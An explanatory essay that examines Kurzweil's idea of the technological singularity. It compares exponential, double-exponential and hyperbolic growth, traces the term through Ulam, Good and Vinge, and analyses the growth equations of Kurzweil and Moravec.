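# Kurzweil's Singularity: Finite Growth, Mathematical Infinity and the 2045 Date

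## What is a mathematical singularity, and how did the word reach technology?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines more intelligent than people, or the pace of invention, change human life so fast that nobody can foresee the outcome. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, helped popularize the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

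The word comes from mathematics, where it has a stricter meaning. A singularity of a function is a point at which the function has no proper value, often because its values grow without limit near that point. For example, as x shrinks toward zero, 1/x grows past a hundred, a thousand and a million, and at zero it is undefined. In technology, the equivalent would be a date at which an equation for, say, computing speed gives infinity. Only some growth equations have such a date, and a graph's steepness isn't enough to tell whether it shows one of them.

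### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. A simple example is 2^t, where t is the time in years, which has a constant doubling time of one year. The quantity grows quickly, reaching 1,024 after ten years and about 10^30 after a hundred, but it is finite at every date. When people say that an exponential "goes to infinity", they mean that it will eventually pass any given level, not that it becomes infinite in a particular year.

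In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^t). This quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. After ten years it has 309 digits, but it is still finite because each year contains only a finite number of doublings.

Hyperbolic growth follows 1/(T - t), or a power of it, where T is a fixed date. If T is 10, with t in years, the formula gives 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9 and 100 at t = 9.99. At t = 10 it has no value, because it would require dividing by zero. The quantity grows without limit as t approaches 10 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches 1 at t = 9, 2 at t = 9.5, 4 at t = 9.75 and 8 at t = 9.875. The doubling times of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 10. After that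 date the formula gives negative values, such as -1 at t = 11, which make no sense for a population or a computer's speed.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. One such curve, with a ceiling of 100, is 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(-t)). Its first values are 1, 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48, which an observer with slightly noisy data could easily mistake for the exponential's 1, 2, 4 and 8. Growth starts to slow once the curve passes half its ceiling.

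| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | t = 9 | t = 9.9 | t = 9.99 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 512 | 955 | 1,017 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^t) | 2 | about 10^154 | about 4 × 10^287 | about 10^306 | about 2 × 10^308 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(10 - t) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | no value |
| S-curve | 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(-t)) | 1 | 83.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.2 |

A curve's size is a poor guide to whether it has a singularity. A hundredth of a year before its singularity, the hyperbola is at only 100, well below the plain exponential and far below the double exponential. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that their percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit, but only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity. Evidence that a technology is growing faster than exponentially would therefore not be evidence that it is heading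 for infinity.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg notes that several researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the history of human population and claimed a good fit. The curve reaches an infinite number of people at some date T. The population has departed from the curve since 1970, but the equation can still be useful for the period it did fit. Sandberg thinks a singularity in a growth model probably marks a change to another kind of growth, or a point near which factors missing from the model start to matter.

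### The centre of a black hole and its horizon

Physics has singularities too, and writers on technology have borrowed from black holes at least as much as from algebra. A black hole has two features that are easy to confuse. One is the singularity at its centre, where collapsing matter has reached infinite density, according to an article for general readers in the American magazine The Sun. The other is the event horizon, the boundary around the centre that light cannot escape from inside.

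The centre of a black hole is a singularity in the mathematical sense, since Einstein's equations give an infinite value there. Sandberg reads that infinity as a sign that the theory has reached the limit of its application, as with the population curve. Quantities at the horizon need not be infinite. A black hole of a billion solar masses has an average density below that of water, calculated by dividing its mass by the volume inside the horizon, and a traveller crossing that horizon would meet no infinite quantity. The horizon matters to people outside because no signal from within can reach them.

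In forecasting, the word "singularity" covers two separate claims. One is that some quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, and the other is that nobody before that date can tell what comes after it. Either could be true without the other. For example, an economy might grow by finite amounts into a condition that no present-day forecaster could describe.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. That progress, he wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam wrote only that one sentence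 on the subject, and he gave no date for the conversation, no equation, and no quantity that might become infinite. His wording leaves unclear which of the two men used the word, though later writers credit it to von Neumann.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The hyperbola 1/(T - t) has a simpler kind of singularity, a pole, near which the values tend to infinity. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam may have meant only "fundamental" by "essential". But on the following page he compared von Neumann's political forecasts to "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, and a singularity can block such an extension. If he had the mathematics in mind, he more likely meant that extrapolation from the past would stop working than that growth would become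 infinite.

The second idea, that machines could design better machines, arose separately. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was capable enough to design an improved one. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

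Good used the argument to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

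Good's famous passage does not contain the word "singularity", and nothing in it requires an infinity. Good did not say how long each round of design would take or whether the gains would shrink. He suggested a finite value for the machine, a "megakeynes", which was a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. The estimate he used for Keynes was at least 100,000 million pounds. He added that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

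Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to technology. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list, also gives the column as his first published piece on the subject. In it he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison is slightly inexact, because the impenetrability he wanted to convey is a property of a black hole's horizon rather than its centre.

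Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It might arise in computers, in large networks, in people closely enough linked to machines, or through biology. He expected the change to be sudden because machines could open a gap over humans similar to the one humans have over animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines could run such simulations faster still. At that point, he wrote, existing models fail and "a new reality rules".

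Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that once the creative impetus no longer comes from people, what follows is in some sense unknowable to them. He had noticed the effect among science-fiction writers, whose careful extrapolations kept running into an opaque wall. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If nobody managed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance would level off in an S-curve, bringing a golden age but also the end of progress.

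His essay uses the phrase "exponential runaway", but an exponential is finite at every date, and he was probably not choosing among growth laws. He also expected each generation of minds to produce the next on a shorter time scale. That fits either a hyperbola or a double exponential, depending on how quickly the intervals shrink, which he did not specify. Sandberg likewise notes that the essay contains no quantitative model, and that whether its feedback leads to a finite-time infinity depends on the exact form of the equation.

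In September 1998, readers could ask Vinge for a more definite account on an email list for people interested in radical technological change. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), by Finney, Hanson and colleagues, includes his reply. Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than any before. The economist Robin Hanson answered, with some exasperation, that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

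In the same exchange, Hal Finney doubted that the wall was as opaque as it looked. He argued that humans might predict some of what superhuman minds would do while missing most of it. People often say such minds would be to humans as humans are to insects, but even a butterfly that avoids large animals has a limited working model of human beings, and lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from theirs. The objection seems sound as far as it goes, and it makes Vinge's horizon a matter of degree, which Vinge's second point allows.

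So Ulam, Good and Vinge did not claim that anything would actually become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the literal version to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who argued in 1985 that faster computers would mean faster designers of computers. If AI systems double computing speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, the intervals add up to four years, just as the intervals between the hyperbola's doublings add up to one. Chalmers calls this the very strict sense of "singularity" and says the known laws of physics would cut the process short. He uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it diverges to infinity.

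### What the term now covers

Sandberg's survey of the literature lists nine meanings of "singularity", dominated by three groups. The first is accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth of technology together with the economic and social change that goes with it. The second is Good's intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves and superintelligence results. The third is a prediction horizon, as in Vinge. Sandberg separately lists infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time, and remarks that few if any people find it plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory an infinite amount of information accumulates as a collapsing universe ends.

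A few writers use the word in an almost opposite sense, for the midpoint of an S-curve, when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. They could give the same date as someone who means an intelligence explosion and still disagree with that person about nearly everything else.

Many writers mix several meanings of "singularity", and Sandberg cites Vinge's 1993 essay as one example. He thinks the word's mathematical overtones have also done harm, because some critics assume that a technological singularity must involve a real infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That objection is strong against infinite progress but much weaker against accelerating change, the heading under which he places Kurzweil.

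## What does Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

Kurzweil's singularity is classed as accelerating change because he has said since 2001 that growth will stay finite. He expects a time when technology changes too fast for unaided human brains to follow. His wording for that time has changed considerably, and some of the changes affect whether 2045 can be a special date.

### Fast but finite growth

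Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) is named after his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He called the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, when technology appears to grow at infinite speed. He added that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The apparent infinity depends on the observer. Progress will seem to explode, he wrote, from the "limited and linear perspective of contemporary humans".

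In the essay, Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend some of it making themselves more intelligent still. Once they were thinking a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. These speeds are enormous but finite. In a 2003 exchange about growth equations with the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil said outright that he was not defining a mathematical singularity.

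In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He repeated the passage about the vertical phase almost word for word, writing that before the middle of the century growth rates would be steep enough to look vertical but would "still be finite".

One calculation in the book can give the opposite impression. Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress was equal to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He wrote that the world would make another 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, and the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess continues this series with "and so on" and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd.

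Kurzweil's stated rule is that the pace of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive 20-year portions of progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. Kurzweil's fourteen and seven are rough versions of the first two. These intervals shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so progress never becomes infinite. If they kept halving from fourteen years instead, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028.

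Kurzweil (2006) explained "singularity" differently in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of the 2005 book. He wrote that the metaphor referred "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon around a black hole, and that discussions of infinity were therefore "not relevant".

Kurzweil's most explicit statement is in the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he calls the term a metaphor and writes that his prediction "does not suggest that rates of change will actually become infinite". He argues that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He thinks a physical singularity doesn't either, because quantum mechanics has no means of accounting for an infinite amount of mass. He traces the word to division by zero and to the centre of a black hole. In 2006 he had pointed to the black hole's horizon instead,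 but he made the same claim about growth.

### From rupture to merger

Kurzweil's description of how the singularity will feel has changed. In the 2001 essay he defined it as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In the 2005 book he still described a rupture, but only from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", meaning people who have not added technology to their brains.

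That limit is hard to reconcile with *The Singularity*, a talk he gave for the website Edge at about the time of the essay. He said that people who choose to remain biological "really won't notice it". To them the machines would seem like friendly servants who take care of all their needs, using only a tiny fraction of the machines' thinking. Both statements can be true if the rupture is in what unenhanced people could understand, while their daily lives remain comfortable. But then it is unclear who would experience a rupture, since enhanced people could keep up with the change and unenhanced people would miss most of it. The rupture is clearest to someone looking ahead from today, and Kurzweil likewise writes in the 2001 essay that the event appears abrupt from "our currently limited perspective".

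By 2024 Kurzweil was defining the singularity as the merger of people with machines. In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects nanotechnology to connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity", he writes. He does not mention a rupture there, and he promises that people will improve their minds quickly enough to adapt to the transition as it happens.

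The merger was part of the idea from the start. The 2001 essay says that humans will become vastly smarter as they merge with their technology, and the 2005 book calls the singularity the "culmination" of that merger. For the book's fifteenth anniversary, *celebrating*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, shortened this to saying that the singularity "will be a merger". Only the emphasis has changed since 2001, but this affects how to check the forecast. A rupture depends on the pace of change, while a merger also requires working connections between brains and computers. If superhuman AI were running in data centres in 2045 and nobody had such a connection, the forecast would be arguably right under the 2001 definition and wrong under the 2024 one.

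Kurzweil has also called the singularity a period in 2005, "not a discrete event" in 2006 and an event in 2024. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, describes the concept as "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That description is partly fair, although his writings don't show whether the vagueness is deliberate.

### Kelly's objection: the steep part is always at the edge

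In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his website The Technium, Kelly argued that the vertical phase is a product of how people draw the graph. On linear axes, an exponential looks almost flat at first and almost vertical just before the end, wherever the chart stops. Kelly called the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves along with the people watching it, because if it is that near-vertical stretch, it has been near for as long as exponential growth has been going on.

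His page includes graphs by Philip Winston that show the effect. In the first, the curve turns vertical after 30 years. Extending the chart by ten years flattens that part and makes the curve turn vertical at the new edge, and each further extension does the same. On a logarithmic axis, where every step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the curve becomes a straight line.

The function 2^t, which doubles once per period, gives the same result. The table describes three square charts of this function, each just tall enough to fit the curve's last value. Here, the bend means the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on the chart.

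| Periods on the chart | Value at the top | Position of the bend | Angle at the right edge | Height of the curve at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | t = 7.2 | 82 degrees | 100% of the chart |
| 20 | about 1 million | t = 16.2 | 86 degrees | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | t = 25.6 | 87 degrees | 0.0001% |

On each chart, the bend comes about three to four and a half periods before the right edge. The growth at t = 10 is the same on all three charts, but on the first that point is the top of a nearly vertical climb, while on the third it is a millionth of the way up, too low to see.

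A hyperbola reaches infinity at a date fixed by its equation, however the chart is drawn. Kurzweil avoided that implausible infinity by choosing exponential growth, which stays finite, but he also gave up the one feature that would have singled out a date. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an online essay, likewise objects that exponential curves have no singular points and look much the same everywhere.

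Kurzweil's own books illustrate the problem. In the 2005 book, he labels the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, on a linear graph and writes that information technology is beginning to reach it. In the 2024 book, he writes that the world entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. The two statements are compatible, since a steep part should follow a knee. But he also writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as when the earlier book came out. On a linear chart one metre tall, drawn to fit the 2024 value, the 2005 value would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above the axis, so a reader would put the knee much later than 2005.

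The quantity plotted matters as much as the choice of axis. If the pace of innovation doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimated, it will be about 23 times as fast in 2045 as it was in 2000. He expected the doublings to come faster, so he would consider 23 too low. He said in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. At that rate, it would grow about 35 trillionfold over the same 45 years. Either curve can look vertical on a chart that ends in 2045, though a 23-fold increase is much smaller than "vertical" suggests.

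### Can the height of the curve mark a date?

In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but he argued that equal stretches of the curve can have very different consequences, depending on how high they are. His example was the Arpanet, the American research network that preceded the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes (connected computers) to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the Internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both increases were three doublings and would look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second had far more effect on the world.

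This shows that one part of an exponential can matter more than another, but it doesn't identify the level that matters, and neither can the formula 2^t. For the Internet, that level depended on facts outside the curve, such as how many people, homes and offices there were to connect. Someone who knew only the node counts would have had no reason to pick 10 million as the important figure over 10,000 or 10 billion.

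A parable in the 2005 book illustrates the point better than the Arpanet does. The owner of a lake worries about lily pads, which double in number every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the water, he thinks it is safe to go on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, they have covered the whole lake and killed his fish. Seven doublings multiply the lily pads by 128, which is enough to take them from just under 1% of the lake to all of it. The lake fills up on a definite date, which depends on its area and stays the same however the graph is drawn. The growth also stops once the lake is full, but Kurzweil does not include this in the lesson he draws.

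For the singularity, the closest equivalent to the lake's area is the capacity of the human brain. In 2006 Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second as a conservative estimate of the computing needed to reproduce the functions of every brain region. If that figure is right, the date when a computer of a given price reaches it does not depend on the graph, just as the day the lake fills up does not.

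Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, so the 2045 date depends on exceeding the brain by some very large factor. In the 2006 reply he described computers of the 2040s as billions of times more powerful than a simulation of the brain would need, while the 2024 book predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. These are not quite the same quantity, but the choice of factor can move the date by a decade or more. A billion is about ten doublings more than a million, which would take ten years at the yearly doubling of the 2005 book, or about thirteen at the sixteen-month doubling that Kurzweil gives in 2024.

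Another measure could be people's ability to keep up with change, which is closer to Kurzweil's definition. This is also outside the curve, and it should stay roughly constant for unenhanced people, but his definitions don't specify how much change a person can follow in a year. Enhanced people's ability would rise with the technology, so they might never reach a limit. The reply to Kelly therefore supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show that it falls in 2045.

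### How far past the horizon can anyone see?

The event-horizon metaphor suits both finite growth and a gradual merger, since a traveller could cross a very large black hole's horizon without noticing anything unusual. Kelly similarly thought that people living through a technological transition would find life fairly ordinary and recognize the change only afterwards, as must have happened with language.

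The metaphor fits less well on location. A black hole's horizon is at a definite distance from its centre, and an outside observer can calculate that distance from the black hole's mass. A limit of foresight is more like the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship approaches. Kurzweil's own limit seems to have receded. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with machines overtaking human intelligence because he found it difficult to look any further. By 2001, after thinking about it for 20 years, he felt able to understand many aspects of what lay beyond.

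Kurzweil has consistently said that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. In 2006 he supported this by pointing to Stephen Hawking's concession that the radiation from a black hole might carry information about its interior. Nothing in technological history obviously corresponds to that radiation. His better argument is that people can use their intelligence to infer what lies past a horizon even if they cannot see it. Physicists do this for black holes, since Einstein's equations apply on both sides of the horizon. To do the same, a forecaster would need a theory that still works when minds far beyond the human level are making the decisions.

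Kurzweil has used the law of accelerating returns to describe the world after the singularity in some detail. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that most of civilization's intelligence will become nonbiological, and that by 2100 it will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. People will spend more and more of their time in virtual reality, where they can change their bodies. Intelligence will reorganize nearby matter for computation and then spread into the universe as fast as information can travel. The superhuman minds will remain part of human civilization and be devoted to the needs of biological people.

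Vinge made a stronger claim in 1993, that all existing models fail at the singularity. If he is right, a law extrapolated from the history of technology presumably fails too. Kurzweil opened a section of his 2005 book with a long passage from Vinge's paper, including a line about "throwing away all the previous rules". Much of the book nevertheless describes what the new rules will be.

Neither position seems right for every kind of prediction. Estimates of how much computation a given amount of matter can support rest on physics, which superhuman minds would also have to obey. But the prediction that those minds will be devoted servants is about their motives, which Vinge had most reason to call unknowable. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil moves some way towards Vinge, conceding that nobody can say "with confidence" what life will be like after the singularity. Yet he still treats prediction as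 getting gradually harder, which gives no more reason to choose 2045 than the steep part of a graph does.

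## Which growth laws reach infinity, and which did Kurzweil choose?

Kurzweil's claim that growth will be extremely fast but finite comes from a short set of equations. He published them in the 2001 essay and revised them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The revised equations produce a double exponential, which is finite at every date. With small changes, they reach infinity at a finite date, and Kurzweil worked through several such versions before rejecting them.

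### From one exponential to two

The model has two main quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a given cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Here c1 and c2 are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W increases. Knowledge has no natural unit, but the first equation makes it a fixed multiple of V, which people can measure. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1 c2 W. The solution is an exponential, W = W0 e^(c1 c2 t), where W0 is the starting level and e is about 2.718. Computing power grows at the same rate.

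This simple version, with its constant doubling time, didn't match Kurzweil's data. By his count, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He therefore added a third quantity, N, for the resources that the world devotes to computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially, as c3 e^(c4 t), and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computation, which is N times V:

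dW/dt = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t), which is itself an exponential. Adding up that rate over time (integrating it) gives the logarithm of W, so the solution is

W = W0 exp((c1 c2 c3 / c4) e^(c4 t))

where exp(x) means e^x, and W0 is now just a constant rather than the starting level. This is a double exponential. For example, if spending on computers doubles every ten years, the growth rate of knowledge also doubles every ten years. Computing power that doubles every two years at the start will double about every year a decade later, and about every six months a decade after that. The doubling time never reaches zero.

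### The formula in the 2001 essay

The 2001 essay makes the same assumptions but gives a different solution. Apart from a constant factor, Kurzweil wrote it as (C^(at))^(bt) and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to another power only multiplies the exponents. For example, (2^t)^t is 2^(t^2), which grows much more slowly than the double exponential 2^(2^t). At t = 10, the first is about 10^30 and the second about 10^308.

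So the printed formula is the exponential of t squared, and its growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of some measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Kurzweil's equation has such a solution only if the resources N grow linearly, but he had assumed that they grow exponentially. He may have taken the solution for steady growth, C^(bt), and replaced the constant C with a growing quantity. The 2005 formula does solve the equation.

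The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because the curve he fitted to computing data in the same essay is a true double exponential. Sandberg repeats the slip, giving exp(Ct^2) as the solution of Kurzweil's model and calling it a double exponential. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of progress in small arms, distinguishes the two functions, neither of which becomes infinite at any date. It calls one model "quadratic exponential" and the other, which it credits to Kurzweil, double exponential.

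### How feedback produces infinity

Sandberg raises the more serious problem that the model's N grows at its own steady pace regardless of W. He asks why better technology would not make the economy richer and so increase the resources for computing. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become, apart from constants, dW/dt = W^2, whose solution is a hyperbola.

Kurzweil's own account of the law of accelerating returns includes this feedback. In the 2001 essay he writes that as a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to advancing it. In the 2005 appendix he adds that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. Both statements imply that N depends on W, but in his equation N depends only on the date. The finite result therefore depends largely on a simplification that he did not defend.

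Sandberg thinks any positive feedback from W to N would bring a singularity. This is true if N rises as a fixed power of W, even one as small as 0.1, but not if N rises only as the logarithm of W. The logarithmic case is close to the one Kurzweil preferred.

In the appendix, Kurzweil notes that the general power law, dW/dt = W^a, has a singularity whenever a is greater than 1. Starting from W = 1, W becomes infinite at t = 1/(a - 1), which is t = 1 if a is 2, t = 10 if a is 1.1, and t = 100 if a is 1.01. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He found that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

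A distant singularity of this kind would be hard to notice in advance. With an exponent of 1.01, W becomes infinite at t = 100, which a plain exponential never does. At t = 10, however, W has grown about 38,000-fold and the exponential about 22,000-fold. That gap is small compared with the growth itself, and noisy measurements could easily hide it.

Kurzweil also considers dW/dt = C^W, where C is greater than 1. He had called the assumption V = c1 W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit, a better chip layout and a better algorithm might each double a computer's speed, together making it eight times as fast. If each unit of knowledge doubles computing power, V is 2^W, and if knowledge grows in proportion to V, dW/dt is also 2^W. Kurzweil described the exponential assumption as more realistic, but it leads to the infinity he wanted to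 avoid. Starting from W = 0, W reaches infinity at t = 1/ln C (ln is the natural logarithm), or about 1.44 when C is 2.

### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999) had started from the same idea in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), and chose units that reduce this to V = exp(W). If a fixed number of people work unaided at a steady pace, W rises steadily and V = exp(t). Moravec called this steady exponential growth in computing power Moore's law.

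He then supposed that computers alone produce new knowledge. Knowledge now grows at a rate equal to V, so dW/dt = exp(W), which is Kurzweil's C^W with C equal to e. The solution is V = -1/t, which is again a hyperbola, with t negative before the singularity at t = 0. V reaches infinity there even though knowledge grows much more slowly than computing power, with W only about 14 when V reaches a million.

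In Moravec's third case, which he considered the most realistic, people work at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is V = 1/(exp(-t) - 1), again with a singularity at t = 0. Long before that date the computers contribute almost nothing, and growth looks like ordinary Moore's law. At t = -5, about seven Moore's-law doublings before the singularity, V is less than 1% above the plain exponential, so an observer would find a good exponential fit and no sign of the singularity. V is 58% above the exponential at t = -1 and more than ten times as high at t = -0.1.

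Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect. He tried weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(sqrt(W)) and even V = W^2, and the singularity remained. He interpreted V = W^2 as the case where the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With the human contribution included, this case gives W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.57. The curve became an ordinary exponential only when V = W, so the boundary between growth with and without a singularity had to lie between V = W and V = W^2.

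### A test for infinity

There is a general way to locate that boundary. Suppose that W grows at a rate f(W), which depends only on the level that W has reached. At that rate, a small increase dW takes a time of dW/f(W). The total time to reach infinity is the sum of these small times over every level from the start upwards:

time to infinity = the integral of dW/f(W), from the starting level to infinity

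If the integral is finite, the law has a singularity at that date; otherwise, W stays finite at every date. The test works as long as f(W) is always positive, so that growth never stops. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) calls it Osgood's test, while Ord calls it the blow-up condition.

The time to reach a level W differs greatly among three growth laws that each start from W = 1 with a rate constant of 1. For dW/dt = W, it is ln W, which grows without limit as W increases. For dW/dt = W^2, it is 1 - 1/W, which never exceeds 1, so the singularity is at t = 1. For dW/dt = W(1 + ln W), it is ln(1 + ln W), which grows extremely slowly but also without limit.

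| Growth law | Solution | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dW/dt = W | exp(t) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| dW/dt = W(1 + ln W) | exp(exp(t) - 1) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 5.57 | 595 |
| dW/dt = W^2 | 1/(1 - t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | no meaning |

The second law, a double exponential, does not reach infinity in finite time because its doubling times shrink too slowly. The first four doublings take 0.53, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.20 units of time. They roughly follow the pattern 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. Under the third law, dW/dt = W^2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hundredth doubling takes about 0.01 units under the second law and less than 10^-30 under the third.

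The second law also gives exactly the same curve as Kurzweil's model with growing resources if all the constants in that model are 1, so a good fit to the curve can't show which mechanism is at work. If spending on computers stopped growing, the model with resources would fall back to a plain exponential, but the second law would not change because it doesn't include spending.

In 2003 Moravec explored the boundary by adding logarithms to the growth rate. He found that a rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, but x(1 + log x)² gives a singularity at t = 1 in the same units. Multiplying x(1 + log x) by the logarithm of a logarithm instead gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, and each further layer of logarithms adds another exponential. Ord describes the same family and calls it a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth that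 reaches infinity.

Kurzweil chose a law from this zone. The last equation in his appendix is dW/dt = W + W ln W, the second law in the table. He gives its solution as exp(e^t), but that function solves dW/dt = W ln W. The exact solution to his equation, starting from W = 1, is exp(exp(t) - 1), as listed in the table and as Moravec had found. The two functions differ only by a constant factor of e, so the mistake does not affect whether growth stays finite.

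### Does a finite world rule out the other laws?

In the appendix, Kurzweil gives three reasons for choosing the double exponential. One is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite, an objection he had already made in his 2003 correspondence with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil thought the data might justify a double exponential, but he ruled out anything faster because he considered infinite information unlikely.

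This is a good reason to think that nothing will become infinite, but a poor reason for choosing between growth laws, because exponentials and double exponentials also pass every finite limit if they continue long enough. Suppose the limit of knowledge were 10^50 times the starting level. In the table's units, the exponential would reach it at about t = 115, the double exponential at about t = 4.8 and the hyperbola just before t = 1. Each law would have to stop holding when it reached that limit.

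Kurzweil accepts this for his own law. He wrote in 2001 that growth would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century, but that those limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries. If a double exponential can be a useful description until it meets a limit, so can a hyperbola. Ord argues this for models of AI, where hyperbolic growth could fit over a large range of capabilities before something stopped it.

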